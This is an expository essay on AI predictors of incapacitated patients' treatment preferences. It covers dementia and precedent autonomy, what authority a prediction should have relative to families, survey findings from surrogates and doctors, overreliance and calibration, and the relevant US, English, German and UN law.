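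Cordeiro and Kirjanenko want the discussion to include family, close friends and support workers as well as doctors and AI. Their case supports them, since the most useful witness is someone who wouldn't be on any list of next of kin. But they chose the details of the case, and different details could favor the model. If Stephan had kept writing emails and Emily had moved away five years ago, the model would have more recent evidence than she would. Earp and colleagues make this point about relatives, who may have been out of touch during the weeks or months before the illness. Marta needs to know how recent each source's information about Stephan is, whether the source is a person or an AI. If the antibiotics clear his confusion before she has to operate, she should also ask Stephan himself.

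### When dementia changes what a person cares about

Dementia is harder because the change comes with the loss of capacity. In the best-known discussion, *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin describes Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her regularly considered her one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book jumped from day to day. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, with full capacity, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now gets pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

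Dworkin argues that the earlier refusal has authority. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, in living the kind of life one thinks good. A man who wants to be a loyal friend or to die as he lived has critical interests, which can be met or defeated without his feeling anything. On Dworkin's account, we respect autonomy because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so she has lost the ability that the right to autonomy protects. But she had it when she signed the refusal, and her last years are still part of the life she was shaping. Philosophers call her earlier right "precedent autonomy", and *Consent for others* calls basing later decisions on it the "extension view". Dworkin accepts that people might have other reasons for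 not letting a cheerful woman die, but he thinks they cannot claim to be respecting her autonomy.

This view is the most favorable to a model built on old data. The right data would come from the years before dementia, and developers could leave out everything Margo said afterwards. They would still have to separate her convictions from her tastes, and most emails are about everyday matters. Dworkin's argument from autonomy also relies on a document she signed. If she had signed nothing, a model might still show that being kept alive with dementia would go against her critical interests. That would be a reason to let her die, but there would be no earlier decision to obey.

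Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that many people take things as they come instead of living by a lifelong plan, and that it is strange to put such a plan ahead of the interests of a patient who is enjoying herself now. People also write directives without knowing much about dementia, and nobody checks that they understand what they are refusing. Unlike a competent patient who learns more, Margo can't revise her directive. Dresser would have doctors look mainly at what life is like for the patient in front of them. A model trained on Margo's old emails could add almost nothing to that assessment, but nurses who see whether she smiles when the music starts could help.

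Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) disagrees with both. She accepts Dworkin's emphasis on autonomy but thinks his standard for it is too demanding, because a person can value something without being able to consider her life as a whole. Valuing differs from wanting. Someone who values helping others thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and feels ashamed when she fails to help. Jaworska argues that many patients in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's still value things in this sense, even though they need help to work out what to do about them. In her view, caregivers should provide that help and act on the values the patients have now.

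On Jaworska's view, excluding data from after a patient loses capacity would remove some of the most important evidence. Developers would have to record what the patient still cares about, perhaps from conversations with her caregivers. Even then, a few halting remarks from last month might count for little against forty years of fluent emails, just as Alice's doubts counted for little against her many messages about her church's teaching. Earp and colleagues agree that others should inquire into an incapacitated patient's current attitudes, partly as clues to her earlier preferences and partly because they may deserve consideration in their own right. They don't explain what a predictor should do when her current attitudes conflict with her earlier preferences.

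Courts have faced such conflicts too. Margaret Bentley, a former nurse in British Columbia, wrote in 1991 that she wanted no nourishment or liquids if she became incurably ill. After she developed advanced Alzheimer's, she opened her mouth when staff put a spoon to her lips. Her family went to court to stop the feeding, and in 2014 the judge ruled that she was consenting by opening her mouth. Hall's *Dementia, Decision-Making, and the Modern (Adult) Guardianship Paradigm* uses the case to ask what consent and decisions mean for someone so changed by dementia. A predictor trained on everything Mrs. Bentley wrote would presumably have forecast a refusal. That forecast would have matched her wishes when she wrote the statement, but on the judge's reasoning it would not have changed the ruling.

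In the English case *Re M*, the court ruled that doctors could not lawfully withdraw artificial feeding from a woman in a minimally conscious state. Sheather (2013) uses the case to ask how far to respect a patient's earlier choices when she left no legally binding advance decision, and notes that a person can still have an interest in her own well-being after losing many mental abilities. A court that hesitates to rely on a patient's actual statements is unlikely to give more weight to a prediction of what she would have said.

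Letting others decide that a patient has changed is risky. Nicholas and colleagues and the October 2026 survey both found that people are more willing to ignore a request for life-extending treatment if the patient has dementia. Dresser's argument was meant to protect people like Margo from their own earlier refusals of treatment, but relatives could use the same reasoning to discard an earlier request for it. A rule that lets a patient's present contentment override a refusal should not also let others override a request because they have a low opinion of life with dementia.

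#### Changes that nobody can preview

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it and it changes what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. A childless man can't decide whether to become a father just by consulting his present preferences, because he doesn't know what fatherhood is like for him and it may change those preferences. Emily Walsh applied this idea to dementia in 2020. She argued that people who write advance directives can't know what having dementia will be like or what they will then care about, so their directives have less moral weight than most people assume. The title of Paul's reply, *Whose Preferences?*, fairly summarizes what remains in dispute even when everyone knows exactly what the earlier and later person each want.

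Old data are a poor guide across such a change. Stephan wrote his posts about blindness and immobility before he had experienced either. Data about other people may be more useful, because some of them have been through the change. If most people who dreaded losing a leg are glad to be alive two years after the operation, that is evidence about Stephan that his own writing could not provide. This gives the population predictor an unexpected advantage over the personal one, provided that its survey includes people who live with the condition as well as people who are imagining it.

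Such data still can't determine whose preferences should take priority. If Mrs. Petrie survives with a tracheostomy, she may come to accept her daughters-in-law washing her, and a good model might predict that she will. Her children would then have a prediction of how she would feel about her life next year, but they would still have to decide whether to treat her acceptance as a reason to operate or as the loss of something she used to care about.

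She could have told them in advance, because a form that asks for permission to use a predictor could also ask, "If I later seem content with a life I have said I would refuse, should my doctors follow my earlier wishes or go by how I seem at the time?" Someone who shares Dworkin's view would choose the earlier wishes, and someone closer to Dresser would choose how she seems at the time. Walsh could object that people answering this question don't understand what they are deciding about either. That is a good reason to discount a confident "my earlier wishes, whatever happens", but a much weaker reason to discount a choice to leave the matter open.

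## Who decides once the system has answered

Suppose Mrs. Petrie never authorized an AI, and her hospital has a population predictor that gives a 65% chance she would refuse the tracheostomy. Her son thinks the prediction is right, but her daughter, who remembers the remark about pride, disagrees. The doctor's next step depends on how much authority the prediction has.

### Three roles for a prediction

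Annette Rid and David Wendler, who worked out the full proposal for a population predictor, describe three roles for it:

- *An aid to discussion.* The doctor tells the family what the system predicts, and they consider it along with everything else they know.
- *A weak default.* The doctors follow the prediction unless the surrogate rejects it.
- *A strong default.* The doctors follow the prediction unless someone gives them compelling reasons not to.

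In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) would use the predictor only when it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment would be medically best.

If the 65% prediction is used as an aid to discussion, Mrs. Petrie's children might start talking about what she meant by "dependent" and soon forget the number. A weak default works less well for this family because it assumes that there is one surrogate or that the surrogates agree. If one child's objection is enough, the daughter decides alone. If both have to object, her objection fails because the son agrees with the prediction. A hospital would need to choose between these rules before a particular case arose.

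If the system's prediction were a strong default, the daughter would need compelling reasons to override it, and she has only a remark that nobody else remembers. A doctor who required written evidence would dismiss the remark, although much of what families know about a patient comes from conversation. Many relatives who could correct a wrong prediction would have no better evidence than hers.

Rid and Wendler's planned survey would also ask people how strongly they held each preference, which could help a hospital choose between the roles. If most women like Mrs. Petrie would refuse but few feel strongly about it, there is little reason to make her daughter prove her case.

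The 2016 survey whose wording Frey and colleagues criticized also asked people what role they would want a predictor to play if they lost capacity in a car accident. Refolo and colleagues report that 78.9% of the 1,169 respondents wanted it to play some part. Most of these supporters, 54% of all respondents, only wanted their family to receive the prediction. About one respondent in four wanted doctors to follow the prediction by default, 18% unless the family objected and 7% even if it did.

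### Should an accurate system outrank the family?

Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, go further than Rid and Wendler. They argue that Lamanna and Byrne's "autonomy algorithm" should have sole authority to decide for adults who once had capacity, appointed no surrogate, left no directive about their treatment, and produced enough data for a system to infer their values. Patients could opt out beforehand.

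Hubbard and Greenblum start from the reasons for letting relatives decide. A relative usually knows the patient better than the doctors do, and is more likely to act on the patient's preferences than on anyone else's. Hubbard and Greenblum draw two criteria for choosing a surrogate from these reasons: epistemic advantage (knowing the patient best) and fidelity (acting on what the patient wanted). They expect the algorithm to do better than relatives on both, and conclude that it should replace the family.

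Their evidence of epistemic advantage is indirect. It includes a finding that a program can judge someone's personality from Facebook likes better than a spouse can, and a study in which more agreeable men with prostate cancer wanted life support less. Even if both findings are right, combining them may predict little about what a patient wants. Suppose that a program's estimate of agreeableness has a correlation of 0.5 with the real trait, and the trait has a correlation of 0.2 with wanting life support (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If the likes predict the preference only through this trait, the correlation between the estimate and the preference is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in what people want.

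On fidelity, Hubbard and Greenblum point out that relatives are often anxious or depressed, misunderstand the patient's condition, and confuse their own wishes with the patient's. Software has no wishes to confuse with the patient's, but Hubbard and Greenblum accept that the companies that build and sell it could tilt it toward expensive treatments, and they want regulators and independent auditors to guard against this.

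They would also introduce the algorithm gradually, first as one input to discussions with the family. Even under the final policy, relatives who disagreed could present evidence for their view. If that evidence could change the decision, "sole authority" would be close to a strong default.

#### If accuracy were all that mattered

Suppose the system is much more accurate than Mrs. Petrie's children. If a surrogate's authority rested only on accuracy, the right to decide would belong to whoever predicts best. That might be a neighbor, or the estranged mother whom Mainz's Adam wanted to exclude. The right could also pass from one company's software to another's after an update.

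If accuracy alone settled who decides, a more accurate system would displace even a surrogate the patient had appointed. Hubbard and Greenblum make an exception for appointed surrogates, but the 2006 review by Shalowitz's team found that they predict patients' choices no better than next of kin do. The exception must therefore rest on the patient having chosen the surrogate, and the right to opt out has the same basis. So Hubbard and Greenblum already accept that a patient's choice of who decides can outweigh a better prediction.

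This matters for patients who made no choice, because a default policy should resemble what most people would choose. Hubbard and Greenblum reasonably cite the 2016 survey as a sign that most patients want an algorithm to be at least part of the process, but only 7% of respondents wanted a prediction to prevail over their family's objection.

#### Other grounds for a surrogate's authority

*Autonomy, shared agency and prediction* argues that a surrogate whom the patient chose can respect the patient's autonomy through shared agency, which a predictor can't do. Two people who have long settled important things together may regard a decision by one of them as partly the other's. This is plausible for a couple married for forty years, but much less so for a nephew who decides only because he comes next on a legal list.

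Families may also have a claim of their own. Hubbard and Greenblum attribute to Buchanan and Brock the idea that everyone has a strong interest in close relationships, which outsiders damage when they overrule a family. Hubbard and Greenblum reply that if this interest could outweigh a prediction of what the patient wants, it could also outweigh the choice of a patient who is awake, which they consider absurd. Their reply fails if a real refusal carries the authority of the person making it and a prediction does not, because a family's interest could then outweigh the prediction but not the refusal.

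Still, this interest can't justify much. Wilkinson and colleagues note that surrogates in many parts of the world are not free to make whatever decision they personally prefer. No hospital should let a man refuse a week of antibiotics for his unconscious sister because he finds the visits upsetting. Patients also seem to value their family's involvement partly because they assume relatives know what they would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* cites a finding that only 21.8% still put family involvement first once they learned that relatives often don't know the patient's preferences. But patients care about more than family involvement and accuracy. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) found that no single goal for how others decide had clear majority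 support.

The best reason to keep a human surrogate, even if the system were perfectly accurate, is that someone has to follow the patient's care after the first decision. If Mrs. Petrie has the operation, someone has to notice that she seems distressed, ask why the doctors have changed her drugs, agree to another three weeks on the ventilator and perhaps ask them to stop treatment. That person also has to answer to the rest of the family for what happened. A system could make a new prediction at each stage, but only if someone noticed that there was a new question and asked it.

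### What surrogates and doctors want

The 26 people interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* had all made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one of them supported the idea of a predictor, on the assumption that it would make surrogates more accurate. Some wanted a place to start, and one thought it would teach surrogates what their job was. A woman deciding for her husband of more than 60 years found it reassuring that other people had contributed to the data, because it meant "you're not alone in this mess".

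However, 24 of the 26 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use the predictor. They reasoned that surrogates carry the responsibility and should therefore have the authority. Giving surrogates that authority rules out a strong default and conflicts with the wishes of patients who want the most accurate method even if their family would rather not use it. The study suggests that patients and surrogates discuss this beforehand, and that patients who can't reach agreement consider appointing someone else.

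According to the study's abstract, all five opponents cited best interests, but their reasons in the interviews were more varied. Two thought surrogates should choose what was medically best, one doubted that anyone would know enough about a patient who had nobody close, and another feared that algorithms discriminate.

Several supporters thought a predictor would be useful for other families but not for theirs, because they already knew what the patient wanted. They may have been right, but many confident partners in the Swiss survey were wrong, so some of these families could benefit most. Confidence also protects surrogates from distress. A prediction that contradicts a confident daughter's view could lead to a better decision but leave her feeling worse about it for years.

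The German survey, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, asked 200 anesthesiologists and 200 internists to imagine a hospital program that predicts patients' preferences from their medical records. The doctors were hesitant but did not reject it. In their written comments, 122 mentioned faster decisions as an advantage and 88 mentioned objectivity. The most common worry was that decisions would become less humane (146 doctors), an objection that better accuracy would not remove. The next most common worries were overreliance, particularly among inexperienced colleagues (55), and wrong predictions (46).

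The doctors thought more highly of clinical ethics services than of the prediction program. In these services, trained staff discuss a difficult case with the team and often the family. One doctor wrote that such a discussion makes everyone pause and ask whether the treatment is doing any good and whether the patient even wants it. The comparison somewhat favors ethics services, since many of the doctors had used one but could only imagine the program. But a prediction that arrives in seconds could leave the team with no reason to pause.

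### Giving in to the answer, or ignoring it

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues imagine Ms. P's children taking turns at her bedside for almost a week before they have to decide about dialysis. According to Earp and colleagues, these critics worry that people facing such a painful choice would find a direct, numerical answer hard to resist. Another critic, Rahimzadeh, adds that relatives who disagree with the system may feel they now have to prove their case.

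Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect families to explain themselves, and that relatives who don't want this pressure can choose not to hear the prediction. Not hearing it protects them only if the doctor hasn't heard it either. A doctor who knows that the system predicted refusal may more sharply question a daughter who wants treatment, and the daughter would not know why.

The wording of the answer can make this worse. The 2024 proposal acknowledges that a language model can sound equally confident whether or not it has good grounds, and suggests that the system state how certain it is. Such estimates would help only if they were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions labelled "80% certain" turned out to be right. If only 60% were right, the label would make the problem worse. Developers can check calibration on people who still have capacity.

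The P4-DT study suggests that surrogates can also rely too little on a model's predictions. If the study covered 60 decisions, surrogates got four more right after seeing the predictions, but would have got 16 more right by copying the model every time.

This does not prove that they ignored good advice. They may have made four good changes and no bad ones, or ten good changes and six bad ones. To see why the difference matters, suppose surrogates and a system predict 100 decisions and at first disagree about 40. The system is right in 28 of those cases and the surrogates in 12.

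| What the surrogates do when they disagree with the system | Mistakes corrected | Right answers given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change their answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change it at random a quarter of the time | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Always change it | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| Change it when the system's evidence is better than theirs | 20 | 3 | 17 |

The selective surrogates do slightly better than those who always give in, although they change their minds in only 23 of the 40 cases. To be selective, they need to see what the prediction is based on. Mrs. Petrie's daughter can judge whether the system has misread a letter, but if she is shown only a figure of 65%, she has nothing to compare with what she knows.

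A hospital could ask each relative to write down what they think the patient would want, and why, before anyone sees the prediction. The doctor could then show them the patient's own words, followed by the probability. Relatives would be less likely to let the probability replace what they already knew, though writing down their view may also make them more stubborn. Researchers could test different orders of these steps in a trial, recording separately how often relatives' judgments got better and how often they got worse.

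Earp and colleagues hope that surrogates who disagree with the system will consider whether their own emotional needs or money worries are influencing them. They also think a prediction could help a son who has always obeyed an authoritarian father and now has to decide for him, even if the son eventually rejects it, as long as he feels free to.

### Patients with nobody to speak for them

The case for using a predictor is strongest when the hospital can find no relatives or friends, because the predictor would displace no family and the alternative may be a doctor's guess about a stranger. But most of the proposed safeguards depend on a surrogate.

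A default is weak only if someone can reject it, so for a patient with no one to speak for them, it would work like an order. Nobody can tell the doctor that the data are out of date or that the patient used to joke about such things. Nobody will ask why the hospital stopped treatment either, so these patients are most at risk if a hospital uses predictors to save money.

Consent is another obstacle. Earp and colleagues would at first require explicit consent for a personal predictor, but nobody can give it for a patient who has no surrogate and gave no permission in advance. Their rule would therefore exclude many of the patients whom the system could help most.

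A population predictor needs only a few facts from the medical record, but it may be less accurate for patients without family. Many people who refuse treatment in a survey may do so to avoid burdening their family, a reason that doesn't apply to these patients. If the survey didn't ask about family burden, the model would still use those answers to predict what these patients want.

Someone outside the treating team should therefore examine the prediction and argue against it. In England, an independent mental capacity advocate could do this. The law ordinarily requires the National Health Service to appoint one when it proposes serious medical treatment for a patient who lacks capacity and has nobody except paid carers to consult, and doctors must take the advocate's information into account. With that safeguard, a prediction seems a reasonable way to choose between two treatments that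 doctors consider equally good, but it is a poor basis for withholding a treatment they would otherwise provide.

### What the law allows

The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023) is a model law that the Uniform Law Commission wrote for US states to adopt. The Act requires both appointed agents and default surrogates to be individuals, so signing a form like CareDecider's would not make software anyone's agent. If the patient appointed nobody, authority goes first to a person they identified less formally, then to a spouse or partner, and then to adult children and parents. Mrs. Petrie's children would have equal standing, and the doctor would follow the majority. If two children disagree, there is no majority, and the Act leaves the decision to the state's other laws.

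A surrogate under the Act must follow any instructions in a directive, and otherwise the patient's goals, preferences and wishes as far as these are known or "reasonably ascertainable". The surrogate decides by the patient's best interests only when they are neither. A predictor might help a surrogate ascertain a preference that the patient had. But Mrs. Petrie never formed a preference about tracheostomies, and it is much less clear that a surrogate can ascertain one for her. The Act has no provision on statistical predictions.

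In England, relatives have no automatic right to decide. Unless the patient gave someone a lasting power of attorney or a court appointed a deputy, the doctors decide in the patient's best interests, and a serious dispute can go to the Court of Protection. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors to consider the patient's past wishes, particularly written statements, and to consult family and carers where practicable and appropriate. A prediction could be part of this evidence. But the Act forbids determining best interests "merely" on the basis of a person's age or appearance, or of a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. A doctor who relied only on a demographic model would risk breaking that rule.

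German law is more specific about evidence. Under section 1827 of the Civil Code, if no directive fits the situation, the patient's representative must establish the patient's treatment wishes or presumed will. The presumed will must be based on "concrete indications", particularly earlier statements, ethical or religious convictions and other personal values. The representative is someone the patient authorized or a court-appointed custodian. Since 2023 a spouse can also act for up to six months, but adult children have no such automatic power.

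Mrs. Petrie's letter is such an indication, and a system that found it would help the representative do what the law requires. Her age and widowhood don't seem to be indications of her will in this sense. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so a court might accept a prediction as supporting evidence. If the representative and the doctor disagree about her will, a refusal that could lead to her death needs a court's approval.

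Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must ensure that this support respects the person's rights, will and preferences and is free of undue influence. Britain and Germany have ratified the convention, while the United States has only signed it. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should abolish substitute decision-making. It also concluded that if nobody can determine an adult's will after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences instead of best interests. Many governments have not fully adopted these positions.

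A predictor could contribute to that interpretation for someone who can't communicate at all. But Schwan's patient Dilara, who has dementia and refuses dialysis, is expressing a will now, and Article 12 entitles her to help in understanding and communicating her choice. A system that explained dialysis to her in simple words would fit the article much better than one that predicted what she used to want.

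None of these laws forbids a doctor or relative from looking at a prediction, so a hospital could probably use one to aid discussion if it had the right to use the data. A weak default would also be possible if the person with legal authority could actually reject it. A strong default is harder to defend because it would let software limit a surrogate's authority without a basis in these laws. Hubbard and Greenblum's policy would require new laws. The 2024 proposal for a personal predictor starts by accepting existing law and lets surrogates with legal authority decide what role the predictor plays.

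### Use in hospitals

As of December 2026, no hospital is known to use a preference predictor to make treatment decisions for incapacitated patients. In March 2025, Refolo and colleagues found no working prototype for clinical practice. Researchers have since tested several prototypes, including the Swiss models and P4-DT, but on people who could still answer for themselves.

The first realistic setting may be a narrow one, such as intensive care for severe brain injury. Ferrario and colleagues use this example because decisions there can't wait long and patients usually can't take part. A hospital could begin by recording predictions that neither doctors nor family see, then compare them with what patients who recover say they would have wanted. This would leave out everyone who died, but it would put no patient at risk from a bad prediction.

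Families can consult an AI even if the hospital doesn't provide one. Mrs. Petrie's son could describe his mother to an ordinary chatbot, ask what she would want, and present the answer to her doctor as his own view. Accuracy tests of medical predictors wouldn't apply to that answer, and the doctor would probably have to ask him to find out where it came from.
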